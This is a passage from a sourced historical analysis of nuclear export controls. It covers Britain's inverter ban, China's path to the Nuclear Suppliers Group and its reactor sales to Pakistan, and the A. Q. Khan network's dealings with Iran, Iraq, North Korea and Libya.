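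A manufacturer who recognised the specification and a diplomat who knew the factory exposed the inverter order, but neither had the power to stop it. Britain's 1970 export control order did not cover inverters, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's first guidelines left out dual-use items. In July 1978 the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, told parliament that Emerson had needed no licence. By then Britain had brought equipment "specially designed" for centrifuges under control, but it was unclear whether this covered Emerson's inverters. A paper in the same Foreign Office file, summarised in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), argued that the patented features of Emerson's design were not specific to centrifuges.

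Dell was answering Frank Allaun, a Labour MP and anti-nuclear campaigner, and some histories of Pakistan's programme credit Allaun's questions with alerting the government to the problem. Craig shows that this is wrong, because officials had already been worried about the inverters for well over a year. He also rejects the popular view that Britain and the United States were incompetent or secretly content to let Pakistan build a bomb. He blames the incomplete trigger list, the difficulty of proving what the inverters were for, and ministers' fear of being accused of harming British companies. The archives support his account of what officials knew, but the government's response looks worse, because two years passed between the discovery of the first order and the change in the law.

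The United States did not hurry them. In April 1978 Joseph Nye, the State Department official in charge of nonproliferation, questioned the quality of the British intelligence. American agencies had no evidence of their own that Pakistan was planning to enrich uranium, and the US government was concentrating on the French reprocessing plant.

### The argument over a ban

The case against controlling inverters was reasonable. End use was, as usual, difficult to judge. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a letter pointing out that several countries made inverters, so a British refusal might break contracts while only delaying Pakistan. Burdess feared that a refusal would make Pakistan's buyers more secretive. Emerson's personnel manager told the Guardian that there was "nothing magic" about the equipment and that Swindon should have the business rather than anyone else.

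Officials also considered asking Pakistan for a written assurance about the end use of the inverters. In 1977 one official had favoured the idea because a refusal would be informative and would give Britain something to show the other suppliers. But by August 1978 David Hannay, who headed the Foreign Office's energy department, expected Pakistan to promise that the inverters had nothing to do with a bomb. Britain would then have to allow the export or publicly call the Pakistanis liars.

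The energy secretary, Tony Benn, and the foreign secretary, David Owen, decided on a ban and accepted that exporters would bear the cost, which Craig notes was only a few million pounds. The same government kept trying to sell Jaguar strike aircraft to India, a deal worth far more, although American officials warned that the sale would push Pakistan further towards nuclear weapons.

The control took effect on 9 November 1978. It applied to inverters with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz, whatever their destination, as a trade minister explained in the parliamentary record, Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). This was a better rule than one about "specially designed" equipment because an exporter can measure a frequency, while an argument about what a designer intended can go on for months.

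Owen also tried to keep Pakistan from placing the order elsewhere. On 26 October, two weeks before the control began, he had started a diplomatic campaign to get other supplier countries to adopt similar rules. Officials had concluded that France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland could certainly make the inverters, and that Austria, Australia, Canada, Japan and Sweden had the necessary technology. Most of the governments Britain approached were sympathetic. West Germany replied that its controls already covered inverters. The National Security Archive's *Electronic Briefing Book No. 352* (2011) calls West Germany's general confidence in its controls misplaced, because Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use technology there.

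It is still unclear how many inverters left Britain before the ban. A shipment for Pakistan sailed from Tilbury in August 1978. *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises an official reply that described it as a common industrial power supply, unrelated to the Weargate contract. Allaun claimed the following year that the shipment had proved relevant to the weapons programme, and that a third of the order had gone out before the ban. The minister who replied neither confirmed nor denied the figure. But Lord Trefgarne, speaking for the government in Hansard's *HL Deb 09 July 1979 vol 401 cc645-7* (1979), admitted that Britain had supplied some inverters, and that Pakistan's enrichment plant might have used components sent in 1978.

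### How the buyers adapted

Pakistan did not necessarily need more finished inverters from Swindon. According to the Foreign Office paper on Emerson's design, Pakistan already had similar inverters from an earlier contract, engineers trained to maintain and repair them, and comprehensive information on how they worked. It could ask an ordinary electronics company to copy them, or buy components and assemble them. Britain tried to close part of this route in 1979 with a further order extending controls to parts and sub-assemblies (Hansard, *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W*, 1979).

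The buyers also returned to the same factory. In 1980 Emerson told the Department of Energy about another possible order for Pakistan, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). The company had lost money on the Weargate contract and was willing to fill the new order, but knew this would look bad if it became public. The department agreed to consider the technical details and the likely end use, which nobody had been required to do in 1976.

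As suppliers started to identify Pakistan's purchasing channels, Khan's laboratory began hiding prohibited centrifuge parts inside much larger orders for goods it did not need, to disguise the parts or overwhelm the officials who had to check the list. This account comes from the journalist Mark Hibbs, whose reporting Arms Control Wonk's *KRL Junk Orders* (2005) summarised, and it lacks the documentary support that the inverter case has. The method costs the buyer only money and would suit a licensing system in which officials have limited time for each application.

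In December 1978 the CIA judged that the suppliers' efforts had not been enough, and that Pakistan might obtain the main parts it lacked. American officials still thought that controls could delay the programme and make it more expensive. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, but its plant at Kahuta did not work fully until 1984. Breivik and Toft attribute the delay mainly to technical problems that Pakistan could not solve with purchases. Political pressure led the engineers to take shortcuts, and centrifuges broke down and had to be replaced. Export controls may have made these problems worse, but it is hard to say by how much.

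### From buying to selling

Khan had run the enrichment programme almost independently since July 1976, when Bhutto gave him his own laboratory after Khan quarrelled with Pakistan's atomic energy commission. By the mid-1980s the programme was replacing its P1 centrifuges with the P2, which by Laufer's account could spin twice as fast. That left Khan with P1 machines and parts that were obsolete in Pakistan but valuable to a country with no centrifuges. Some later went to Iran.

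Khan also "reportedly" began to order twice as many components as Pakistan needed, according to Laufer, though the evidence for this is thin. If he did, he could build up an export business without foreign observers noticing a change, because the suppliers and shipping routes were the same as before. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services assumed everything was for Pakistan's own programme.

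Khan's foreign suppliers had reason to continue because, Albright and Hinderstein write, exports brought in profits and gave them more business. Some of the people investigators pursued after 2003 had been in the trade for decades. Gotthard Lerch worked in the 1970s and early 1980s for Leybold Heraeus, a German vacuum equipment maker and major supplier to several secret weapons programmes, including Pakistan's. Switzerland arrested him in 2004 over allegations that he had tried to obtain centrifuge parts for Libya. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss citizen, had previously been suspected of supplying centrifuge-related goods to Pakistan and Iraq. These were allegations, not court findings, when Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2005.

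Khan's laboratory had also learned to make centrifuges and had written down how. From 1987 its scientists published papers on building them from maraging steel, including details that Western governments would have kept secret. Khan wrote that he wanted to "pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy", though the papers may also have served as advertisements. The network kept more detailed material for its customers. Albright and Hinderstein consider its collection of designs and manufacturing manuals the key to its success. A workshop with no experience of centrifuges could make a part from such a manual if it had the right machines and metal. Khan could copy the manuals for every customer and workshop, unlike his surplus P1 centrifuges, which he could sell only once.

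## China as a supplier outside the Group before 2004

China's government knowingly helped Pakistan's nuclear program, while Khan's buyers in Europe had to hide their purpose from governments that wanted to stop them. China had nuclear weapons and a border dispute with India, and it followed none of the suppliers' common rules. It rejected the NPT as unfair to developing countries until 1992 and stayed outside the NSG until 2004. Between those dates it accepted commitments one at a time, so whether a particular sale broke a promise depends on when it took place.

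| Date | China's step | What it promised about exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Joined the IAEA | To ask buyers to accept safeguards on Chinese supplies |
| March 1992 | Joined the NPT | Not to help other states make nuclear weapons, and to sell nuclear material and specially designed equipment only under safeguards |
| May 1996 | Issued a statement after selling magnets to Pakistan | Not to assist facilities without safeguards |
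| September and October 1997 | Issued nuclear export rules, joined the Zangger Committee, wrote to Washington about Iran | To control trigger-list items and start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran |
| June 1998 | Issued dual-use export rules | To license dual-use nuclear items |
| May 2004 | Joined the NSG | To require full-scope safeguards for new supplies |

### Exports before the treaty

China made its most serious transfer before any of these promises. In 1983 US intelligence discovered that China had given Pakistan the complete design of a nuclear weapon it had already tested, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* (1991). US officials had a model of the weapon built, about the size of a soccer ball, and showed it to Pakistani diplomats. US weapons experts judged that the design would work even with small manufacturing errors.

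The Wisconsin Project was campaigning for trade penalties against China and relied partly on unnamed officials, but later evidence supports its account of the design. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2005), a report for the US Congress, describes an intelligence finding that Khan sold Libya a bomb design he had received from China in the early 1980s in exchange for his centrifuge technology. If so, the designs Khan took from the Netherlands had helped him get a bomb design within about a decade.

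China also reportedly gave Pakistan enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs. The evidence is weaker, because it comes from press reports and unnamed officials, and the Wisconsin Project was unsure of the quantity. No safeguards applied to either transfer. The NPT would have forbidden both, but China had not joined it.

In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. American officials initialled a nuclear trade agreement with China that April, partly because of the toast. Soon afterwards, US intelligence observed Chinese scientists still working at Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment plant.

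China's exports also helped India, which is harder to explain as strategy. From 1982 to 1987 a West German broker, Alfred Hempel, sold India at least 130 tonnes of Chinese heavy water. India needed about 240 tonnes to start a new reactor near Madras, and its own plants had made no more than 180 tonnes. Other exporters would have insisted on inspecting the reactor, but Hempel's first 60 tonnes came without conditions, so India could use the reactor's plutonium for weapons. Hempel made his last shipment in 1987, three years after China told the IAEA it would ask buyers to accept safeguards.

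The Wisconsin Project's evidence for these sales is relatively good, because it includes German audits of Hempel's accounts and diplomatic correspondence. When West Germany asked in 1981 about Chinese uranium that Hempel had sent to Argentina, a Chinese official replied that the broker had guaranteed a West German end user. That might excuse one sale, but Chinese companies kept supplying Hempel after several governments had complained. The auditors found that he had bribed his Chinese partners. French diplomats who asked in Beijing about his trade concluded that China had no real policy, and that each department was trying to earn foreign currency in its own way.

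In April 1991 the Washington Times revealed that China was building a reactor in Algeria, which had not joined the NPT. The site was remote and had no power lines, and an anti-aircraft battery stood nearby. Algeria gave the reactor's output as 15 megawatts, but some American analysts thought the cooling towers could serve a reactor of up to 60 megawatts. The Wisconsin Project calculated that even 15 megawatts would yield about 4.5 kilograms of plutonium a year, compared with the 6.1 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

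According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996), China at first denied the report, but on 30 April it confirmed that it had agreed in 1983 to supply a small reactor. It said it had not needed to require safeguards because it joined the IAEA only in 1984. The dates were right, but the defence was weak because China had two years after its promise to the IAEA to ask Algeria for inspections before construction began in 1986, the date given in the Wisconsin Project's *China Nuclear Milestones*. Algeria offered inspections after the newspaper exposed the project, and it joined the NPT in 1995. Both governments admitted the sale, but the suspected military purpose remained an inference from the site and the reactor's size.

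### The ring magnets

Between December 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese state company shipped about 5,000 ring magnets to Khan's laboratory at Kahuta. The magnets were for bearings that hold the top of a centrifuge's spinning rotor. The order cost about $70,000. Kahuta was not under safeguards, and China was by then a party to the NPT.

The Washington Times published leaked intelligence about the sale of ring magnets to Pakistan on 5 February 1996. China's vice foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, did not deny the sale but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". That would be a poor defence if the magnets counted as equipment specially designed for enrichment, because the NPT requires safeguards on such equipment even when it is sold for peaceful purposes. The evidence for this sale is stronger than for any other Chinese transfer to Pakistan in the 1990s. In January 1997 the State Department confirmed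 that a Chinese entity had sent a large number of ring magnets for Pakistan's enrichment programme.

American officials agreed that the magnets had arrived but disagreed about who in China had known of the sale. The CIA director, John Deutch, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved it, and the defence secretary, William Perry, agreed. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury departments and the trade representative's office said there was no solid proof of this. The seller was a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation, which answered to the State Council, China's cabinet, but a state company can sell $70,000 worth of magnets without the prime minister's approval.

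US law provided for sanctions, and the broadest would have hit the whole Chinese government and many American companies. Boeing and Westinghouse told the White House that they would lose business in China. Officials considered penalising only the nuclear corporation, or imposing sanctions and then waiving them. At the end of February the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, had the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, suspend new financing for deals in China for a month while he sought more information. The timing was also awkward, because Christopher wanted China's help with peace talks on Korea, and in March China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carriers.

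On 10 May the State Department announced it would impose no sanctions on China or Pakistan. It reported that Chinese leaders insisted they had not known of the sale, and said there was no evidence that the government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's weapons programme. Deutch could have been right and the leaders truthful if someone below them had approved the sale. But the decision not to impose sanctions let China avoid responsibility for a company it owned. That September Congress added language on "persons" to the law governing the Export-Import Bank, presumably so that officials could penalise a company without having to show what its government knew.

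In return, the Clinton administration got a promise from China's foreign ministry, which said on 11 May 1996 that "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities." China also agreed to talks on export controls. The statement did not mention magnets, and China reportedly refused American requests to make broader pledges in public. China had claimed since 1984 that it asked its customers to accept safeguards, so a sceptic could say that Washington had accepted an old promise instead of imposing a penalty.

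But the new wording was better than the old because it relied on a fact nobody disputed, that inspectors were barred from Kahuta, rather than on whether a magnet was specially designed for a centrifuge, which people can argue about. A ban on assisting the facility also covered goods that no control list mentioned. The decision not to impose sanctions is harder to judge. Sanctions might have deterred the next sale, or they might have ended the talks that produced China's export rules the following year. I think a smaller penalty aimed at the seller would probably have been better than a broad one or none.

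### Khushab and the test of the pledge

The next allegation came within five months, in October 1996, when the Washington Times reported on a CIA document dated 14 September. The document said that China had sold a special industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities in Pakistan, and that Chinese officials planned to submit false papers about the destination. The seller was allegedly the company that had supplied the magnets. According to Kan, the Washington Post added that the equipment was for a reactor Pakistan was building at Khushab. The reactor would produce plutonium for weapons, and inspectors could not visit it.

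The State Department replied that it had not concluded China had broken its May pledge. It did not say publicly whether the transfer had taken place before or after 11 May, though the NPT applied in either case. If the equipment arrived in early September, as the CIA reportedly wrote in its document, delivery came after the pledge even if the contract came before it.

The trade press had suspected Chinese help with the Khushab reactor since 1994. In 2000 some former American officials suspected that China had also equipped the plant that made the reactor's heavy water. Clinton administration officials denied this but said they did not know where the plant had come from. The evidence for Khushab rests largely on leaks and on suspicions that other officials rejected, so it is much weaker than the evidence for the magnets. American intelligence nevertheless told Congress in 1997 that China had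 been the "principal supplier" to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996. In November 2003 it still could not rule out continuing contacts.

### Iran and the blueprint

Iran was a different kind of customer because it had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards, so the suppliers' main rule did not bar reactor sales to it. Anthony Lake, President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, said in July 1996 that China had met its legal obligations under the NPT with regard to Iran. Washington still objected because it believed Iran wanted a bomb and would use civil technology to prepare for one.

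In November 1991, after press reports of secret cooperation, China acknowledged contracts to supply Iran with a small research reactor and a calutron, a machine that separates isotopes with magnets. Iraq had used calutrons in its secret enrichment programme. When IAEA officials visited Iran in February 1992, they found that the Chinese machine was set up to separate zinc, not uranium, and saw no sign of weapons work at the sites they were shown. But China had also supplied Iran with 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991, and the IAEA learned of it only in 2003. When China signed these deals, it had promised to ask for safeguards but had not yet joined the NPT.

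China withdrew from some of the larger sales. American pressure apparently stopped the sale of a 25 to 30 megawatt research reactor, big enough to make plutonium. In 1995 China suspended a deal for two power reactors, though disputes over money, design and the site had already delayed it.

The most consequential item China supplied may have been a blueprint for a uranium conversion plant in Iran. A Chinese company had planned to build the plant near Isfahan to turn uranium ore into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. China cancelled the sale, but Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, told Congress that it had already given Iran the blueprint. China was by then a party to the NPT, but the treaty's safeguards condition does not cover technology. The NSG's guidelines, published in 1978, did cover it, so as a member China would at least have had to treat the blueprint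 as a controlled export.

In October 1997, just before a summit in Washington, China's foreign minister promised in a confidential letter to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. He made exceptions for a small research reactor and a factory for reactor fuel cladding. Three months later, US officials discovered that the company that had sold the magnets was negotiating to supply Isfahan with hundreds of tonnes of a chemical used to make uranium hexafluoride, using false end-user papers. After Washington protested, Beijing stopped the sale. The company either did not know about the promise or ignored it, but US officials could still hold the Chinese government to it.

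### Why China changed

American bargaining explains much of the timing. In August 1991 China announced that it would join the NPT, when Western governments were shunning it over the Tiananmen Square killings and the Gulf War had made them more worried about secret weapons programmes. Washington could also offer nuclear exports. A nuclear cooperation agreement had been in force since 1985, but American companies could not export under it until the president certified China's behaviour. Negotiations over the certification began in 1995. In the autumn of 1997 China issued its export rules, joined the Zangger Committee and gave up new deals with Iran, and Clinton signed the certification in January 1998.

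In 1995 the United States asked China to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee. China chose the committee, the smaller concession, because its members do not require full-scope safeguards and Chinese companies were building a power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. The best account of these talks is the testimony of John Wolf, the State Department official in charge of nonproliferation, in the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004).

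China's own interests had also changed. The Congressional Research Service lists several reasons for the earlier exports: foreign currency, influence in countries that the West refused to supply, access to oil, and profits for well-connected arms traders. By the mid-1990s China wanted foreign help with its own power reactors, and some officials may have valued this more than a difficult sale to Iran, which was short of money and could turn to Russia. The exports also caused problems closer to home, since India cited China's nuclear ties with Pakistan when it tested weapons in May 1998. When Congressman Gary Ackerman asked what China would gain from the NSG, Wolf said that China would help to set the rules for nuclear trade, but he declined to "testify for China".

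Better law also helps explain the change, though it explains how China restrained its companies more than why. Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* gives a favourable account of Beijing's move from administrative orders to published export law, which a more open economy needed. China borrowed some of this law from the NSG. In 1997, Chinese negotiators said they could not draw up a dual-use list in time for the summit. When an American diplomat pointed out that the NSG's list already existed in Chinese, they answered that they could not slavishly copy other people's work. The list China published the next year matched the NSG's, including the indentations.

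Enforcement lagged behind the rules. Wolf told Congress in 2004 that many Chinese companies still did not believe they had to stop risky exports, especially of missile and chemical goods, though he thought the nuclear record was better. The government's lack of control over companies cannot excuse all of these dealings. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had testified that February that Chinese entities were involved in nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, and that the government was unaware of this only "in some cases".

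The difference in how China treated Iran and Pakistan is probably the best evidence about its motives, and it suggests that American pressure worked where China had little at stake. China gave up most of its nuclear trade with Iran, a customer it could do without, in exchange for American concessions. It never gave up nuclear trade with Pakistan, an ally against India, and accepted each new rule in a form that let that trade continue.

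### Joining with a contract in hand

China signed the contract for the first Chashma reactor, of 300 megawatts, on 31 December 1991, ten weeks before it joined the NPT. Germany and France had declined to sell Pakistan a reactor. China could have signed after joining the treaty, which required only the safeguards on the reactor itself that Pakistan accepted. The NSG required more, but its rules exempted contracts that a country had signed before becoming a member. From 2002 Chinese diplomats asked how this "grandfather clause" worked, which Wolf took as a sign that they were serious about joining.

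According to Wolf, China applied to join the Group on 26 January 2004. It signed the contract for a second reactor, Chashma-2, on 5 May and had joined by the end of that month.

At the committee's hearing on 18 May, Ackerman asked Wolf whether he had seen the contract that was supposed to qualify for the exemption. Wolf had not, and was not aware that the US government had asked for it, only that it had asked for "full information". Ackerman compared this to letting someone into your house because he says he has a warrant. Another Democrat, Tom Lantos, warned that China might later justify more reactors as "follow on contracts", and wanted the exact scope of the Pakistani deal in writing before China joined.

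Wolf replied that Chashma-2 would be under safeguards and that Washington could not stop it. The administration wanted China to follow the same rules as other exporters and to hear objections from forty governments instead of one. It also expected China to support American proposals to restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. These were sensible reasons to admit China, but admitting it did not require leaving the exemption vague. The United States and the other members were in the strongest position to insist on a list of what the exemption covered before China joined, because afterwards the consensus rule let China block any decision against itself.

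### The reactors that followed

Lantos's warning proved accurate. In March 2010 Mark Hibbs, by then at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, saw two more reactors for Chashma on a display panel at a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing. Hibbs (2011), in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, reports that, according to people present in 2004, China had told members it would sell Pakistan no power reactors beyond the first two and had listed the goods it still owed. Outsiders cannot check this account.

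China maintained that it had already committed itself to the sale, citing a 2003 contract, according to The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal*. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* reports that both governments also presented the reactors as a continuation of a 1985 cooperation accord. An accord without a closing date or a list of projects could cover almost anything China chose to build. A State Department official, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement*, said that new reactors at Chashma appeared to go beyond what members had accepted in 2004.

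China could have asked the group for an exemption, as the United States had done for India. The American Foreign Policy Council suggests that China preferred not to ask because members might have refused, and selling after a refusal would have been an open breach. At the 2010 plenary, Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that their exports would follow the guidelines. The other members had no common response, and the Washington Times (2010) quoted Hibbs as saying they were waiting for the United States to take the lead.

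In 2013 China agreed to supply Pakistan with a new reactor design of about 1,000 megawatts that it had never exported. Hibbs (2013) writes in *China Provides Nuclear Reactors to Pakistan* that most NSG members and nearly all parties to the NPT considered this expanding trade inconsistent with China's commitments. A contract from 2003 could hardly have specified this reactor, though a general cooperation agreement would not have needed to specify one.

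China has a better argument in the exemption for India, which it accepted in 2008 while saying that it favoured "non-discrimination". Pakistan wanted the same treatment. If inspections of civil reactors make nuclear trade with one state outside the NPT acceptable, it is difficult to see why the same trade with another is dangerous in itself. Critics can answer that members approved India's exemption by consensus and got commitments in return, whereas China acted alone. They can also point to Khan's sales, which give Pakistan a far worse export record than India's. The fuel China supplies for the Chashma reactors can also free Pakistan's own uranium for weapons, as imported fuel can for India.

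Hibbs and two colleagues proposed in 2011 that the group set conditions under which any country without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civil nuclear trade. This would have required China to bring its sales into an agreed process and given Pakistan an incentive to meet the conditions. Members instead tolerated the sales without approving them, which probably hurt the group's authority more than a formal exemption would have. Still, supplying a power reactor under inspection poses a much smaller proliferation risk than supplying magnets for Kahuta.

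The trade has continued to grow. Pakistan now has six working power reactors, four at Chashma and two at Karachi, all built with Chinese help. They supplied 18.3 percent of its electricity over the past year, according to Dawn's *IAEA okays Pakistan’s application of safeguards at Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026). China and Pakistan broke ground on a fifth reactor at Chashma, a 1,200-megawatt unit, in July 2023. VOA's *China Begins Construction of Pakistan's Largest Nuclear Power Plant* put its cost at $3.5 billion or more.

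On 4 March 2026 the IAEA's board unanimously approved safeguards for the new fifth reactor. The approval settles how inspectors will monitor the reactor, but not whether NSG rules allow China to sell it. During the dispute over the third and fourth reactors, American officials insisted that only the NSG could decide that question. Builders have since put the dome on the fifth reactor, and Gulf News' *Pakistan’s new nuclear plant takes shape ahead of time* reports that it should start producing power in September 2030.

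## What the Khan network sold to Iran, North Korea and Libya

Khan was offering centrifuge technology abroad by January 1984, and after his arrest in 2004 he confessed to selling to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A man who claimed to speak for him had also approached Iraq. Outsiders' knowledge of each deal depends mostly on what IAEA inspectors could see. Libya showed them nearly everything after 2003, Iran showed them some things after long arguments, and North Korea showed them nothing.

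Evidence about the network's sales falls into three categories: what inspectors saw or sampled themselves (inspected), what buyers and members of the network told them (confessed), and what analysts worked out from indirect signs (inferred). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), its closing account of the Libyan programme, explains how the agency grades confessions. A government's statement is "consistent" if it fits everything the inspectors know. It is "not inconsistent" if too little evidence survives to confirm it but nothing credible contradicts it.

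### Iran

Iran tried to buy nuclear technology openly before it turned to Khan. Western contracts worth about $10 billion lapsed after the 1979 revolution, and in the 1980s several other countries failed to provide the reactors Iran wanted. On 28 February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister about acquiring centrifuge technology and said the work should be "treated fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed the letter a week later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007) reports that inspectors obtained a copy of the endorsed letter twenty years afterwards.

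The only record of the network's offer that year is one handwritten page, whose writer nobody has identified. The page lists a dismantled sample centrifuge with its drawings, plans for a "complete plant", materials for 2,000 centrifuges, and equipment for turning enriched uranium gas back into metal and casting it. Two IAEA reports titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, issued in September and November 2005, describe the offer.

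Iran says it took only drawings, specifications and some parts of two dismantled machines, and bought some of the other equipment directly from other suppliers. Iran had hidden its programme for years, but the agency found this account consistent with interviews with members of the network and with its own enquiries about Iran's purchases. The detailed drawings covered the manufacture and assembly of P1 parts and the layout of a hall for 2,000 centrifuges. Many dated from the years when Khan's laboratory was building its own first machines.

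Iran also says it declined the casting equipment. But its papers included 15 pages on turning uranium gas into metal and shaping it into hemispheres, like the halves of a bomb core. Iran said the network had supplied these pages without being asked, and inspectors saw no sign that anyone in Iran had tried the process. The pages are better evidence about the sellers than about Iran. The sellers seem to have assumed in 1987 that a customer for centrifuges might want a bomb.

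Iran says three researchers then worked on the P1 for six years without contacting the network. The IAEA calls this account "not inconsistent". In 1993 the sellers offered parts for 500 P1 machines. Iran says they made the offer orally to an employee of a company that bought computers for the state planning organisation, but the IAEA could not confirm this.

Iran's account of what followed changed when inspectors checked the paperwork. Iran had said its officials first met the sellers in October 1994, but shipping papers showed deliveries starting in January of that year. Iran then reported that one official had made two earlier trips in 1993, and stamps in his passport appeared to confirm them. The IAEA noted that the shipping papers recorded four shipments but did not list their contents. The figure of 500 machines therefore still depends on what those involved have admitted.

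The agency inferred from interviews with Libyan officials and network members that most of these goods were originally meant for Libya. Libya had agreed to buy P1 technology in 1991, but a United Nations embargo the following year interrupted the deal and left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists also described seeing and receiving some of the equipment stored there.

The Iranians complained about the quality of the parts. According to the IAEA, they met the intermediaries up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to discuss the faults and ask technical questions. Members of the network confirmed that it gave the Iranians a full set of P2 drawings as compensation at a meeting in Dubai in 1996.

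Iran says it lacked the skills to work on the P2, so nobody did until 2002. In 2005 the agency doubted this, because the contractor who took on the work had adapted the design to a different rotor material soon after he supposedly first saw the drawings. In 2007, however, the agency still had no credible evidence that Iran had bought P2 machines or parts before 2002.

The longest dispute was about particles of highly enriched uranium that inspectors found on Iranian equipment. Iran said it had never used centrifuges to enrich beyond 1.2 percent and that the particles came from imported parts. Diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure* said inspectors were confident Khan's network had shipped the parts from Pakistan. The inspectors were still inferring this, because Pakistan had refused to provide uranium samples for comparison. In May 2005 Pakistan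 sent centrifuge parts for testing, and the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

### An offer that Iraq distrusted

The evidence about Iraq is unusually detailed for a sale that apparently never took place. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, UN inspectors found documents at his farm. One was an Iraqi intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It records a meeting with an intermediary who said he represented Khan.

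Albright and Hinderstein describe how the intermediary offered Iraq bomb designs and help with enriching uranium and building the weapon. Khan would get materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. According to the memo, Khan could not come in person while war threatened, but a meeting in Greece with another go-between was possible. The Iraqi agents thought the motive was money.

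Officials in Iraq's weapons programme suspected a sting, because Pakistan was an American ally, but advised the agents to ask for a sample. The programme's former leaders later told inspectors that none came. War began about three months after the memo, so the Iraqis may have run out of time. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making any offer, and IAEA inspectors had not resolved the question when they left Iraq in December 1998.

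The memo itself has been inspected, but the claim that the intermediary spoke for Khan is an inference. It is a strong one because he described much the same package that Libya later bought: enrichment technology, a bomb design and purchasing through Dubai.

Albright and Hinderstein say the network also offered aid to Egypt and Syria, and possibly to Saudi Arabia. They report that Egypt apparently refused, and that Pakistani investigators found no sign of help reaching Syria. Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, though a visit is weak evidence that he offered help there and even weaker evidence that he sold anything. One of the countries was Afghanistan, which led to suspicions that he or his associates had offered help to al-Qaeda.

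### North Korea

Khan confessed to supplying North Korea, but investigators had little to check his confession against. Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2005 that the evidence strongly suggested North Korea had received at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of potential suppliers. The lists may have been as useful as the machines, given how much Khan's own list of European companies had helped Pakistan. North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme but had dropped the denial by 2010, when it showed American visitors an enrichment plant.

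The trade with North Korea probably began with missiles. Khan travelled to North Korea, and North Koreans visited his laboratory until at least 2001. Pakistan's government said these contacts concerned conventional weapons. This was partly plausible, because the laboratory also built the Ghauri missile, which experts widely regard as a version of North Korea's Nodong. Many analysts suspect that Pakistan, or Khan, gave North Korea centrifuge technology in partial exchange for missile technology.

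If that is right, the government had a reason to know about the payment. Albright and Hinderstein think Pakistani officials are more likely to have known about or approved North Korea's purchases than any other customer's. The exchange is still an inference from visits and motives.

The evidence on North Korea is thinner than for Iran and Libya because nobody could compare Khan's account with the equipment he sold. In Iran, inspectors took samples from the equipment and interviewed officials. The IAEA had no active investigation of Khan's dealings with North Korea when Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2006, and Pakistan let the agency send him written questions but not interview him. American officials acknowledged that their information was limited, but said North Korea might be close to finishing a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Other governments and independent experts disagreed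 about whether North Korea was that close.

### Libya's order

Libya turned Khan down at first. In January 1984 he described the technology to a senior Libyan official and offered to sell it, but the official thought it required more industry and skilled people than Libya had. After a second round of talks between 1989 and 1991, Libya bought P1 drawings and some parts, which the Libyans thought were poor value.

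Although Libya was cooperating with inspectors, it left these dealings out of the history it gave them in 2003. The IAEA learned of them from members of the network in 2007, and Libya then corrected its account. Albright and Hinderstein had called Libya's account credible, and the IAEA agreed on the whole.

In 1995 Libya revived its programme and went back to the network. Two years later it received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for about 200 more. Some of this equipment was second-hand, and at least one casing had been in use in the supplying country until 1987, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). Libya later placed much larger orders, but most of what it wanted had not arrived when it gave up the programme.

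| Item | What Libya sought | What arrived by the end of 2003 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 centrifuges | 5,000 machines, later 10,000 | Two samples in 2000, then many parts from December 2002, but no rotating parts | Order confessed, and supported by network members and payment records; deliveries inspected |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes, in 2000 and 2001 | Larger figure confessed; delivery inspected |
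| Workshop for making centrifuge parts | A full set of machine tools and furnaces | A large share of the equipment | Inspected |
| Weapon documents | No known specification | Drawings of nearly the whole weapon, in late 2001 or early 2002 | Papers inspected; date confessed; Chinese origin inferred |

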